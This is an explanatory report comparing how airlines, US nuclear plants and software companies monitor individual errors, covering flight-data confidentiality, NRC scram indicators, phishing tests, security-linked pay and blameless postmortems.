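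The law lets an employer collect personal data only for specified purposes and bars it from reusing them in ways incompatible with those purposes. An airline that gathers descent rates to improve safety can't quietly start using them to set bonuses. It also needs a legal basis for each use. Its legal obligation is the basis for a compulsory monitoring programme, but EOFDM says the airline must find another basis, perhaps its legitimate interests, for any other use, such as saving fuel.

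Consent is a doubtful legal basis for using the captain's flight data because it must be freely given, and an employee may not feel able to refuse her employer. A clause in her contract allowing "any use" of the data would therefore give the airline little legal protection.

The captain can also ask to see the data about her. Two people fly the aircraft, so giving her a copy must not harm the other pilot's rights. If the data are wrong, she can have them corrected. A faulty altimeter reading is plainly inaccurate, but the steep approach is less clear, because she did descend at 1,240 feet per minute and would be disputing the label "exceedance". EOFDM concludes that airlines need to remove false detections before they use events to follow up on individuals.

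These rights make secret scoring difficult, but they do not forbid punishment. An employer could state openly that discipline is one of its purposes, then argue that this use is fair and necessary. Airlines cannot easily do this because the aviation rule separately requires their programmes to be non-punitive, but employers in most other industries have no such rule.

### When the airline may learn the name

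The model agreements differ most over who can lift confidentiality, and on what grounds.

| Model | Grounds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EOFDM, 2015 | Recklessness or gross negligence, judged case by case on several sources of information; continuing concerns after training | The airline, which should seek a common position with pilots' representatives |
| IFALPA, 2023 | An event or series of events that the monitoring group thinks requires identification | The whole group, unanimously, including the pilots' association |
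| CASA, 2025 | Signs of gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct; or a pattern of repeated conduct by one person | A designated person, following the operator's written procedures |

IFALPA's version gives the pilots' representative a veto over identifying the crew. This protects pilots from a manager who wants their names for the wrong reasons, but a representative could also use it to shield a reckless colleague. Under the template, the association will "normally agree" to identification when everyone else thinks it is necessary for safety. The representative then notifies the crew, who may bring someone from the association to any interview. No record of the event goes on the pilot's file.

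EOFDM leaves the final decision to the airline and describes the steps that lead to it when a pilot has repeated problems. The safety department keeps a confidential record of the pilot's corrective training. If the training fails or reveals further weaknesses, the record goes to the head of crew training, who takes "appropriate measures". For the conscientious captain, these should mean more training and perhaps a break from flying, with full pay.

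The Australian model comes closest to allowing protection to be removed because of a count alone. A designated person may remove it if information is "part of a pattern of repetitive conduct". There is no stated requirement to warn the pilot first or to rule out the airport, the aircraft and the roster as causes. CASA also defines corrective action as non-punitive because of its purpose, even when the action suspends a person's right to fly. Under the definition used here, a suspension based on the count alone would be punitive whatever its purpose.

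Both EOFDM and CASA describe such cases as very rare, without giving numbers. None of the agreements binds accident investigators, who are entitled to an operator's flight data whatever it has promised its pilots. Courts may obtain the data too, and EOFDM gives the example of judicial authorities seizing all of an airline's flight data and safety reports after an accident. Airlines can limit what a later seizure would reveal by removing names early, and EOFDM suggests doing so after six months. But once the names are removed, an airline may not recognise that a pilot's latest fast descent repeats earlier ones.

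## Nuclear power: indicators on plants and judgements on people

Airlines record data that identify crews, then limit who can see the names. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses power reactors, largely avoids the need for such limits by using indicators that contain no names. Since April 2000, its Reactor Oversight Process has scored whole plants, and the NRC sends more inspectors to those that score poorly. The scores still depend on what individual operators and technicians do, so a manager who wants to improve a plant's score may put pressure on them.

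### How the regulator scores a plant

Plant owners send the NRC data for each indicator every quarter. The NRC compares the results with fixed thresholds and gives each one a colour: green for the expected range, then white, yellow and red as performance gets worse. Inspection findings get the same colours. Power Magazine's 2017 article *Safety Culture* explains how indicators and findings together place each plant in one of five columns. Plants in the first column receive only the standard "baseline" inspections. In later columns the NRC adds inspections of whatever is declining, then meetings with management, and can ultimately order the plant to shut down.

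One indicator counts unplanned scrams. A scram is an emergency shutdown, in which control rods drop into the reactor to stop the chain reaction. Either automatic protection or an operator can trigger it. The NRC divides a reactor's unplanned scrams over the past four quarters by the hours it was critical (sustaining a chain reaction), then multiplies by 7,000. The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), a notice to plant owners, explains that 7,000 hours is about a year's operation at 80 per cent availability.

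The indicator is green up to 3.0, white above that, yellow above 6.0 and red above 25.0. A reactor with three scrams in 7,000 critical hours scores 3.0 and stays green, and a fourth scram turns it white. A single white result normally moves the plant to the second column, where inspectors check that the owner has found and dealt with the causes.

*Safety Culture in the Nuclear Industry*, an early-2000s paper by Bonaca and Powers, two members of the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, lists some of the questions the agency asks at this point: whether the event has happened before, whether several layers of the organisation contributed, and whether the plant's own staff found the problem. The threshold therefore starts an inquiry, as just culture requires, and the inquiry is about the organisation.

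The NRC does not calculate the scram rate for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours in four quarters, because a single scram could then push the rate over the threshold. One scram in 2,000 hours, for example, would give a rate of 3.5. Indicators on individual engineers need a similar minimum, because one person often does too little risky work in a year for a rate to mean much.

Few plants cross a threshold. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of the 95 US reactors in the top category for 2025 and the other five in the second. Bonaca and Powers thought the thresholds too lenient to reveal a declining safety culture early. They also pointed out that the industry had tracked these indicators since the 1980s and learned to score well on them. Several plants that came under intense scrutiny in the 1990s had shown no significant decline on the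 indicators beforehand.

The main example is Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002 its owner discovered a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid, where leaking coolant had corroded the steel. According to a Plain Dealer article from that December, the filters on two radiation monitors had been clogging with rust and coolant residue, sometimes daily. Staff suspected a leak but could not find it, so they moved the monitors' intakes. They also bypassed one of the three sensors on a monitor because it kept setting off alarms. These changes improved the readings, but the lid kept corroding.

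### The dispute over manual scrams

The scram indicator counts a protective action against the plant. An operator who shuts down a reactor by hand because something looks wrong may be doing what the public would want, but if the plant has already had three scrams that year, she also knows that hers may turn the indicator white.

Industry representatives told the NRC on 28 March 2000, days before the new oversight process began, that they feared counting manual scrams would send the wrong message and that operators might hesitate when a shutdown was needed. They proposed counting "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead, meaning any that responded to abnormal conditions and took the reactor from critical to shut down within 15 minutes, whether the operators used control rods, boron or another method.

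The new definition dropped the word "scram" and removed some of the difference in how the indicator treated ways of shutting down. Operators still had an incentive to avoid a shutdown, because a manual shutdown in an emergency would usually count. The definition might also have created an incentive to shut down more slowly, since an operator could keep a shutdown out of the figures by taking 16 minutes to complete it.

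Plants with 21 reactors volunteered for a six-month trial that began in October 2000. The NRC set five tests for the new indicator:

1. Did it produce different data from the existing one?
2. Did a companion indicator, for shutdowns in which the plant also lost its normal means of removing heat, match the old version and past event rates?
3. Could plants report the data accurately without much clarification?
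4. Did it reduce the risk of unintended consequences without adding others?
5. Did it keep the change in paperwork small?

The NRC (2002) announced the result on 1 March 2002. Both indicators captured the same eight scrams during the trial. But when NRC staff applied the new definition to the 92 scrams that plants reported in 2000, before the trial, they found 13 that it would probably have missed. A simple clarification to the definition would have captured six of these. The working group of NRC and industry managers could not find a simple and effective clarification for the other seven.

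The agency concluded that the replacement indicator would not resolve the concern about hesitation and would probably make unintended consequences more likely. It therefore kept the existing indicator, which counts manual scrams, and revised only the definition of a loss of normal heat removal.

Neither NRC document cites a case in which an operator delayed a scram to protect the figures. The agency describes hesitation as a possibility that people had raised. The trial could not have settled whether it happened, because the NRC continued to assess the volunteer plants on the old indicator, so their operators had the same reason as before to avoid a manual scram. The trial also counted shutdowns that took place, whereas the fear was about shutdowns that should have taken place and did not. To find those, someone would have had to review abnormal events and ask whether the operators should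 have acted sooner.

The NRC still had a good reason to count manual scrams. If it counted only automatic ones, an operator who saw an automatic shutdown coming could press the button first and keep the shutdown out of the figures. That would usually be harmless, but it would make the indicator a less useful count of how often things go wrong.

The indicator still counts every unplanned scram, manual or automatic, as Riti (2026) confirms in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, a proposal for the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute. He wants the NRC to abolish a related indicator for scrams with complications, arguing in part that inspectors already follow up every unplanned scram. If so, an operator who shuts down a reactor by hand can expect questions whatever the indicator's colour, and those questions may matter more to her than the score.

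### Event clocks and error rates

The NRC had no indicator for human performance in 2006, but the plants had many of their own. They began developing these after 1997, when the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own evaluation body, made human performance a separate part of its plant reviews. A bad result could affect the plant's overall rating, which got senior managers' attention. *Developing Human Performance Measures* (Hallbert, Joe and colleagues, 2006), a report for the NRC, describes what the plants measured.

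One common measure is the event clock, which counts the days since the last significant event caused by human error. Staff reset the clock when another event meets the site's criteria, and managers track the average time between resets.

Suppose a technician shuts off the wrong pump because two labels look alike, and the clock goes from 61 days to zero. The clock doesn't show her name, but everyone on her shift knows who reset it. If the station had planned a celebration for day 100, her colleagues would also know who had caused them to miss it. The event triggers the reset, which can happen before anyone has asked about the labels.

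The length of a single run is also poor evidence about safety. If events occur at random and average one every 50 days, about 14 per cent of runs will last longer than 100 days and about 18 per cent will end within 10. A manager who praised the long runs and investigated the short ones would often be responding to luck.

Plants also calculate an error rate, usually as errors per 10,000 hours worked. This adjusts for exposure, which matters because a plant brings in many extra workers during a refuelling outage. INPO's version counts problem reports that involve human error, so it would fall if staff became afraid to report, as would the count of crew reports at Shanghai Airlines.

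Some plants partly corrected for this by treating a steady flow of minor error reports as evidence that people were catching problems early. They also tracked the share of problems that staff had found themselves. The technician's report about her own mistake could therefore count against the site in one measure and in its favour in another.

Coaching cards are closer to an individual indicator. An observer watches someone work and records good and bad practices on a card, and the site then looks for trends across the cards. Each card describes one person's behaviour on one job, so a manager who kept the names could build a record on each worker. However, one utility's manual calls for correcting trends, "not each identified undesired behavior", through briefings, training, more coaching and pauses in work to discuss a problem.

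Other measures track how managers respond to errors. One used in the industry was the share of corrective actions that were to "coach the individual" rather than "correct the process". The industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) suggested counting disciplinary actions, anonymous reports and concerns that staff took to outsiders. These measures could show that a plant was becoming punitive before its error rate began to fall because staff were reporting fewer errors. Managers could distort them too, for instance by recording a reprimand as training.

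### Judging the person

Once an error has happened, somebody at the plant has to decide what to do about the person who made it. The US Department of Energy, which owns nuclear laboratories and weapons sites but does not regulate commercial reactors, offers a culpability decision tree in its human performance handbook of 2009. The tree is adapted from James Reason's, and its questions run roughly as follows:

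1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it may be sabotage.
2. Was the person under the influence of an unauthorised substance?
3. Did the person knowingly break a rule? If so, was the rule available, workable, clear and correct? Breaking a good rule may be reckless, while a bad rule points to a fault in the system.
4. Would a comparable colleague have made the same error (the substitution test)? If not, and nothing in the person's training or experience explains it, the error may be negligent.
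5. Does the person have a history of such problems? If so, the error is still blameless but calls for training or counselling.

The technician would very probably be judged blameless. She did not stop the pump on purpose or knowingly break a rule, and a colleague could easily have misread the same labels, so the remedy would be new labels.

The tree cannot produce this result by itself. "Workable" is a matter of opinion, and the manager who answers the question may have written the rule. The last question also requires knowledge of the person's past errors, so a site that asks it must keep a record of them, search its old problem reports or rely on a supervisor's memory, which may be the least fair of the three.

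Staff at Sandia, one of the department's laboratories, taught similar ideas to nuclear trainees from the Gulf states. Thomson (2016), in *Human Performance Improvement (HPI) Overview*, attributes 80 per cent of events to human error, and 70 per cent of those errors to weaknesses in the organisation. On those figures, errors that originate with the individual would explain about 24 per cent of events. The slides do not show how the figures were measured, but if they are even roughly right, a count of each person's errors would mostly reflect problems that the person did not create.

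Behavioural observation is a separate system, meant to detect people who might be a danger to the plant. The NRC's access rule has long required plants to watch everyone who may enter protected areas without an escort. Supervisors and colleagues must report worrying behaviour. A reviewing official then assesses whether the person is still trustworthy and reliable, and can withdraw access in the meantime. A person who loses access can ask for a review, but cannot do most jobs at the plant until it succeeds. Other plants can learn of the decision through a shared database.

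The rule is aimed at saboteurs and people who are unfit for work, and an honest error is not a reason to bar anyone. But a run of errors may look like a sign of drink, illness or distress, and a supervisor who notices it has a duty to report it. A hostile supervisor could abuse this duty by reporting somebody who had raised safety concerns, which is one reason independent review matters.

| Record | Who normally sees it | What can follow |
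|---|---|---|
| Scram indicator | The plant, the NRC and the public | More inspection of the plant |
| Event clock and error rate | Managers and staff at the site | Briefings, pauses in work, training |
| Coaching card | The observer, and those who analyse trends | Coaching, or changes to how the site does a job |
| Decision-tree result | The managers handling the case | Anything from new labels to dismissal |
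| Behavioural observation report | The supervisor and the reviewing official | Loss of access to the plant |

The plant's own management runs all of these except the first. In the programmes that Hallbert and colleagues describe, nobody has the role of an airline's gatekeeper.

### Watts Bar and other chilled workplaces

The NRC has a way to respond when staff become afraid to speak. It expects every plant to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees can raise concerns with managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation. The NRC uses the term "chilling effect" for a perception that someone is suppressing or discouraging concerns, and "chilled work environment" when that perception makes a group of employees or a whole site less willing to raise them.

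The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, owns and runs Watts Bar, a two-reactor plant in Tennessee. In a letter of 23 March 2016, the NRC told the company that the plant's operations department had a chilled work environment, in which operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns through every available channel without fear of retaliation. The agency was also concerned that they might not feel independent enough to make cautious decisions, because people outside the control room had too much influence over them.

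Part of the background was a start-up in November 2015, when operators went ahead despite doubts and the water level in a vessel that controls the reactor's pressure rose unexpectedly. Five years later, in November 2020, the NRC proposed a civil penalty of $903,471 against the company for violations connected with the start-up and with inaccurate information the NRC received afterwards.

The Watts Bar case shows that licensed operators can give way to pressure when caution would delay the work, as the industry had feared in the dispute over manual scrams. But the pressure that concerned the NRC came from managers who wanted the plant running, so the case is not evidence that a scram count or an event clock makes operators hesitate.

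Workers can also become afraid to raise concerns even when managers have not retaliated against anybody. At Palisades in Michigan, the dismissal of some security supervisors led colleagues to believe that the company was punishing the supervisors for raising concerns. According to Power Magazine, an outside investigator hired by management concluded that the company had not discriminated against them. The NRC still reported a chilled work environment in the security department in 2013, and the company does not seem to have realized how widespread the problem was until the agency pointed it out.

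Palisades then worked on communication and training. Allegations to the NRC fell from 11 in 2013 to two in 2016. The drop alone could mean that staff had become more confident or more frightened, but NRC inspectors interviewed staff in late 2015 and found no further signs of a chilled workplace. Most staff said, both in the interviews and in a company survey, that they felt free to speak. An airline or software company that punishes someone after a fair inquiry faces the same difficulty as Palisades, because colleagues who see only the punishment may assume it was unfair.

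Pressure from the regulator can encourage blame. In *Public Comments*, a letter to the NRC, Collins (2004), an engineering analyst at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, argued that Davis-Besse and many other plants felt a need to prove that they were "tough on safety" by blaming, reassigning and dismissing staff. He thought that blame at Davis-Besse had increased after the discovery of the corroded lid and was the main reason people there were still reluctant to speak. This is one outsider's opinion, but the incentive exists because the NRC holds the company responsible, and dismissing somebody is a quick way for the company to show that it has acted.

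Collins preferred the approach Millstone had taken to a different problem, which was that managers punished people for pointing out mistakes. During the plant's recovery, a new leader told his managers to care about quality and about workers, surveyed staff on how the managers behaved, and replaced those who could not meet the standard. Collins believed that this produced an exceptionally healthy culture. The survey was also an individual indicator with severe consequences, though it measured managers rather than operators. If a manager lost his post because of the survey score alone, that use was punitive as defined here. Millstone dropped the surveys after its reactors restarted, and Collins doubted that any manager would volunteer for them.

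### What the records can and cannot show

American nuclear plants count human errors, but the published measures cover sites and departments. Hallbert and colleagues describe no ranking of operators and no standard error score for each worker. Plants do have records that could be used to create either, because problem reports, coaching cards and disciplinary files all concern particular people. A list of official measures doesn't show whether any plant has combined these records internally.

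Some evidence links human performance at a plant to its later safety record. Hallbert and colleagues used an NRC database of human performance problems, drawn from inspection and event reports for 2000 to 2004. When a plant had more than 175 recorded problems in a year, its scram rate was "high" the following year in 18 of 20 cases (90 per cent). Among plants with fewer problems, it was high in 159 of 240 cases (about 66 per cent).

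The difference is less impressive than it looks. The researchers chose their cut-offs partly to get statistically significant results, which makes a chance finding more likely. They also set the threshold for a "high" scram rate at only 0.4, which a single reactor would normally exceed with one scram in a year. When they allowed for each plant's scram rate in the previous year, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). Inspectors also find more problems when they inspect more, so a plant that already worried the NRC would tend to have a higher count.

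A 2010 safety-culture survey covered 97 per cent of operating American nuclear plants, and Power Magazine reports that those with lower scores tended to have more unplanned scrams. Plants where staff saw less of a questioning attitude tended to receive more allegations. These are correlations between whole organisations, so they do not show what happens when a manager starts counting one person's errors, including whether that person then reports fewer of them.

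Error reports are poorly suited to studying under-reporting, because hidden errors do not appear in them. *Organizational Epidemiology and Energy Facilities* (Ayres, 2002), a literature review for EPRI, found that most studies of human error in industry relied only on accident and incident reports. It recommended combining these reports with information about working conditions. To detect under-reporting, researchers would need an independent record of the same work, such as the data from airlines' flight recorders.

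EPRI tried to test whether its organisational indicators could predict performance at two plants. Many of the indicators hardly changed, often because there were no events to count. Plants also changed the indicators' definitions over time, and managers stepped in when they saw a problem, which disrupted the trends the researchers wanted to study. An indicator on an individual engineer would have the same problems, with far fewer events to count.

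Confidentiality limits the evidence further. EPRI reserved several of its reports on nuclear indicators for the companies that had paid for them. The Plain Dealer article describes a confidential INPO study of the 20 most significant American near misses. INPO judged that 14 of them involved staff who did not appreciate the risks of what they were doing. Outsiders cannot check how INPO reached that judgement or what happened to the staff. Bonaca and Powers found utilities reluctant to develop open measures of safety culture and share them with the NRC. They cited one exception, Northeast Utilities, which combined ten indicators into a single index while its nuclear programme was recovering from serious trouble in the 1990s.

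Companies have an understandable reason for this secrecy. At a workshop in 2005, industry participants worried about how the NRC might use their human performance data. They feared the regulator much as a technician may fear her manager, and the fear similarly made them less willing to share information.

### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

The NRC is reducing the inspections that could reveal such problems. A 2024 law directed it to make oversight more efficient, and an executive order of May 2025 directed it to cut unnecessary burdens. The first changes took effect in July 2025, and the agency's commissioners approved a larger set on 25 March 2026. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* estimates that the combined changes, including security changes that were then still proposals, reduce baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent. The agency justifies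 the reduction by citing the industry's improved performance since 2000.

One of the inspections affected examines how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems. The commissioners decided to keep this inspection but hold it every three years, remove two members from the team and limit it to the plant's corrective action programme, according to the memorandum *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). Obadina and Siwy's slides, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, show a team of two instead of four and an average effort of 35 hours a year.

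Under the new procedure, which the NRC (2026) issued on 1 September, inspectors must still confirm that the plant has a safety conscious work environment. A two-person team that visits every three years will have less chance to notice that people in a department have stopped raising concerns. Each plant still has two resident NRC inspectors, and workers can still take allegations directly to the agency, but frightened workers may avoid both.

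The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC is retiring its separate inspection procedures for access authorisation and fitness for duty. This does not remove a plant's duty to observe its staff, but it could make it harder for the NRC to notice if a plant used observation reports unfairly.

The NRC is also relying more on numbers to judge plants. *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a June briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes new quantitative thresholds for deciding whether a deficiency is more than minor, which the NRC hopes will make inspectors' decisions more consistent. The commissioners have also asked staff to reconsider how many findings must share a cause, such as human performance, before they count as a theme.

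The agency expects the new screening to produce fewer documented findings of very low safety significance, so the number of findings will probably fall after March 2026 even if plants are no safer. Anyone who compares figures from before and after that date will have to allow for this.

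## Software companies: phishing tests, security ratings and blameless reviews

Many employers score individual staff on how they handle email, unlike the US nuclear regulator, which scores whole plants. In a phishing simulation, a company sends its staff fake malicious emails and records who clicks the link or enters a password. The company can usually see who failed, whereas an airline can have a gatekeeper keep a captain's name confidential.

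Two other practices can affect how software companies judge their engineers. Some performance reviews now cover security, and many teams write reviews of software failures that deliberately avoid blame.

### How much a click reveals

Two large randomised trials of phishing simulations took place at a mixed business and a hospital group, so click rates among software engineers could differ. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports on a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months the company sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. The employees clicked on 5.7 per cent of the emails, but 32 per cent of the employees clicked at least once, and about 25 per cent also did something dangerous, such as entering a password.

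In a phishing test, half the employees saw a training page after doing something dangerous. That half clicked 3,593 times and the other half 3,087 times, so the training seems to have made people slightly worse at avoiding phishing. One reason may be that the page made people feel safe, as 43 per cent of those who remembered it said in a questionnaire.

Adding warnings to the email program worked much better than trying to correct individual staff. When the program showed a short notice that a message looked suspicious, clicks fell by about two-thirds. The effect may be smaller in practice, because the company put these warnings only on its fake emails and some staff may have learned that a warning meant a test.

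*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who received one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Four groups saw different kinds of training after a click, and a fifth saw only an error page. The trained groups failed the tests 1.7 percentage points less often than the fifth group, a relative reduction of 9.5 per cent in the researchers' model. Few people studied the material, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

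The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. A fake request about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 per cent of recipients, while a fake change to the holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8 per cent. Whoever picks the email therefore largely decides how many people fail, and a comparison between two employees is fair only if both received the same emails.

Even then, a second failure reveals little. If every employee in San Diego had been equally likely to fall for any given email, and had received the eight that the hospital group sent most widely, some would still have failed repeatedly through bad luck. The table compares the actual results with those expected from luck alone.

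| Failures in eight months | Actual share of employees | Share expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 56% | 66% |
| At least 2 | 25.9% | 25% |
| At least 3 | 9.8% | 6% |
| At least 4 | 3.5% | 0.7% |

The last column is approximate because some employees received other emails or missed a month. But a company that set its threshold at two failures would flag about as many people as expected by chance. At four failures, it would flag about five times as many as expected by chance, so most of that group probably were easier to deceive than their colleagues.

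A count of failed phishing tests still would not show why an employee failed them. In the 2021 trial, employees who used computers all day for repetitive tasks in one specialised program failed most often. Their jobs may have given them less practice at judging emails, or more reason to open them.

### Penalties for repeat clickers

Some employers punish staff for security mistakes. CREST's *Phishing your staff*, a summary from a British centre for security research, reports that 88 per cent of the organisations it covers measured click rates and 42 per cent had issued disciplinary warnings for security breaches. Horton (2020), in *4 in 10 firms punish staff for cybersecurity errors*, gives a similar figure from CybSafe, a British security firm. Both disciplinary figures cover security errors in general, so they do not show how many people employers disciplined for failing a phishing test.

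The best argument for a penalty is that it may work where training does not. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested a mild penalty in a trial of 4,554 employees at a Swiss company. Each employee received three fake phishing emails over six weeks. In the penalty groups, anyone who entered a password got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training.

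Among employees who had failed at least once, 26.5 per cent of those who received only the warning clicked on two of the emails and 6.6 per cent clicked on all three. In the control group the figures were 37.0 and 15.0 per cent. The warned employees also entered passwords less often, although the numbers are small. About two of them did so all three times, compared with about ten in the control group.

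However, the control group never learned that it had failed, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the threat from that of a reminder. A better comparison is with employees who saw a training page but received no threat. They clicked more often than the warned employees, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they entered passwords. The researchers think the reminder accounted for most of the effect. The threat may have added something, but six weeks is too short to show whether the effect would last.

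The penalty was light but still punitive under this report's definition, because a manager learned of a subordinate's failure from the test result alone. The trial also tested a reward, a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a fake email, and found no benefit.

Heavier penalties would be hard to justify under just culture. Lain and colleagues concluded in 2024 that people fall for phishing mainly because they aren't paying attention, and rarely because they don't know the rules. Clicking in a hurry is human error in Marx's scheme, and a warning cannot make it reckless the way it can a deliberate shortcut. Compulsory training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier hospital study in which people who had failed at least five tests took such training and kept failing more often than their colleagues.

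Penalties could also stop people from admitting that they have clicked on a real malicious email. Quick reports are valuable because the security team can block the attack before it reaches others. In the last five months of the 2021 trial, staff reports were enough to identify 252 real phishing campaigns. But even without penalties, few people who had been fooled reported it quickly. The company had promised the researchers not to use the results to assess performance, yet only 6 per cent of untrained employees who fell for a fake email reported it immediately.

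Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, opposes punishment for this reason. CybSafe (2019) quotes its guidance: "Never punish users who are struggling to recognise phishing emails." The agency also warns in *Phishing attacks* that no training can teach people to spot every attempt. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it wants people who have clicked to report it promptly and without embarrassment.

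This advice is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. CREST notes that researchers have not directly tested some claims about blame, including the claim that it reduces reporting in the long run. The San Diego trial doesn't provide this evidence, because the hospital group had assured staff that their results would not affect their employment. A test would need to compare how often people report real attacks with and without a penalty for failing fake ones.

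### Microsoft's security priority

Microsoft told its staff on 5 August 2024 that security would count in everyone's performance review. According to GeekWire, which published the memo, a US government review board had called the company's security culture "inadequate" that April. The board was examining an attack in which Chinese hackers are believed to have broken into the mailboxes of more than 500 people.

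The case for the policy starts with the fact that reviews usually reward new features over preventive work. Suppose an engineer can spend a month either releasing a new feature or replacing an old login system that attackers might exploit. The feature will appear in her review, but she won't get a bonus for an attack that never happens because she replaced the login system. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told staff in May to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. An engineer who followed that instruction would have lost money if her manager kept rewarding only features.

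Microsoft's new "Security Core Priority" had a part common to all employees and an optional part for each person's role. TechBriefly's *Microsoft's new policy better security means bigger paychecks* (2024) reports that technical staff had to build security into products from the start of design, while others had to support it in their own work. Employees set their goals in Connect, the company's review system, and discussed progress with their managers two or three times a year. The Connect form included a question about how their actions had made Microsoft more secure.

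The manager's view of the answer could affect pay. *Microsoft ties employee pay to security after IT outage* (Young, 2024) quotes an internal document that called security work "a key input for managers in determining impact and recommending rewards". Promotions and salary increases could also depend on security work, according to The Verge Today's *Microsoft security performance reviews employees top priority*. Microsoft did not tell GeekWire how much money was involved.

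Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* calls the priority a metric, but the memo describes a conversation and does not mention any count of failed tests or security flaws. The policy is less crude than the Dallas hospital's points table because a manager can ask why something went wrong and give credit for work that a count would leave out. But managers have wide discretion, and they may favor employees who describe their work well over those who do better work.

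The policy also gives staff a reason to hide mistakes, because an engineer who admits that her change exposed customers' data is telling the person who recommends her bonus. The memo includes a request for employees to "speak up", and a good manager might count the admission in her favour. But the text GeekWire published contains no promise to protect her pay if she admits a mistake.

In November 2025, Microsoft replaced the separate review questions on security and diversity with more general ones about staff's results, setbacks and goals. The Verge reported the change the next month in an article reposted as Digitpatrox's *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*. The company said at least one review goal must still concern security, and *Updates in two of our core priorities* (Nadella, 2026) still named security as a company-wide priority.

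Microsoft does not seem to have published any evidence that the reviews improved security. An anonymous employee quoted in The Verge's article said that, while the original policy applied, Microsoft added an outside AI model to its programming assistant after "a rushed security review" and against the engineering team's wishes. If that is true, individual goals did not protect the engineers from pressure to release a product.

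### Paying for what the company can measure

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), sets out economists' standard account of what happens when an employer pays for only part of a job. Its result depends on how a worker divides her effort between a task the employer can measure and one it cannot.

Suppose an engineer on a fixed salary willingly spends ten hours a week on security. She can close automated security alerts, which the company counts, or look for flaws in her colleagues' designs, which it can't count. Both kinds of work tire her equally and her pay is the same either way, so she is happy to spend five hours on each, as the company asks.

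The company then pays a bonus for each alert she closes. Each hour she moves from designs to alerts earns her more and leaves her no more tired, so in the simplest version of the model she stops looking at designs altogether, however small the bonus. To make her do both, the company would have to pay the same for an extra hour on either task. It cannot measure the hours she spends thinking about designs, so the best bonus for closing alerts may be zero.

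Overall security can get worse even if she works harder. Suppose each task is of little use without the other, so the benefit to the company is the hours on alerts multiplied by the hours on designs. On a fixed salary she spends 5 hours on each, and the benefit is 5 × 5 = 25. If the bonus leads her to work 12 hours, with 11 of them on alerts, the benefit falls to 11 × 1 = 11. Her score has more than doubled, so a manager who looks only at the score will think the bonus is a success.

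The theory also supports Microsoft's reason for acting. When a company measures and pays for work on features but not security, engineers put less effort into security. The company can respond by rewarding security too, or by reducing the reward for features. Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning supports smaller rewards for features if the company cannot measure security well, but Microsoft's memo did not propose that. Another of their remedies is to give the two tasks to different people, so that a bonus for one cannot draw effort from the other.

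The theory predicts that if pay depends on a safety score, engineers will do more of whatever raises the score and less of the safety work it leaves out. If every alert counted the same, they would close easy ones before dangerous ones. They would also spend less time helping colleagues, much as pilots may fly to suit their personal performance reports. They would be especially likely to report fewer of their own mistakes, because reporting is usually voluntary and may directly lower their score.

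The model's predictions depend on the two tasks competing for the same effort. If closing alerts made the other task easier by teaching the engineer where designs tend to fail, a bonus for alerts could improve both. A manager's overall judgement, as at Microsoft, should also distort effort less than a count if the manager notices the uncounted work. The Swiss trial doesn't really test the theory, because its prize of chocolates was too small to compare with a bonus.

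### Blameless reviews

After a serious outage, many software teams write a blameless review, also called a blameless postmortem, to learn what caused it without faulting anyone. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in a 2012 post, *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*. The phrase "just culture" links the practice to aviation. Google's reliability engineers, who keep its services running, later made blameless reviews one of their principles.

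Teams at Google decide in advance which events require a review. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists common triggers:

- Users notice an outage or a loss of quality beyond a set threshold.
- The company loses any data.
- The engineer on call has to intervene, for example by undoing a software release.
- The team takes longer than a set time to fix the problem.
- The monitoring system fails, which usually means that a person had to discover the incident.

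Anyone with a stake in the event can also request a review. The thresholds apply to the service, not to individual engineers, much as the nuclear regulator's thresholds apply to a plant.

The team then records what happened, how much harm it did, what caused it and what they will change. Google engineer Medrano Llama (2022) gives an invented example in which a search service for Shakespeare's works goes down for 66 minutes after somebody discovers a new sonnet. The review lists two causes, exceptionally high traffic and a fault that used up the servers' resources whenever a search failed. It names the people who wrote it but does not identify who wrote the faulty code.

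Most real failures involve somebody's decision, so the wording needs more care. Suppose an engineer installs a faulty settings file and a payment service stops for 40 minutes. A conventional report might say that she failed to test the file. A blameless one would say that the engineer on call installed a file that the automatic tests did not cover, and that the installation tool sent it to every server at once. That version suggests two repairs: a new test, and a tool that tries each file on a few servers first.

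Leaving an engineer's name out of a blameless review of an outage does not make her anonymous. Her colleagues were probably at work when it happened, and the system that stores the company's code normally records who made each change. Her manager may read the review and decide her bonus a few months later. The outage could influence his decision even if he never mentions it, and she could not easily prove that it did. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* raises the same doubt about companies that call their culture blameless.

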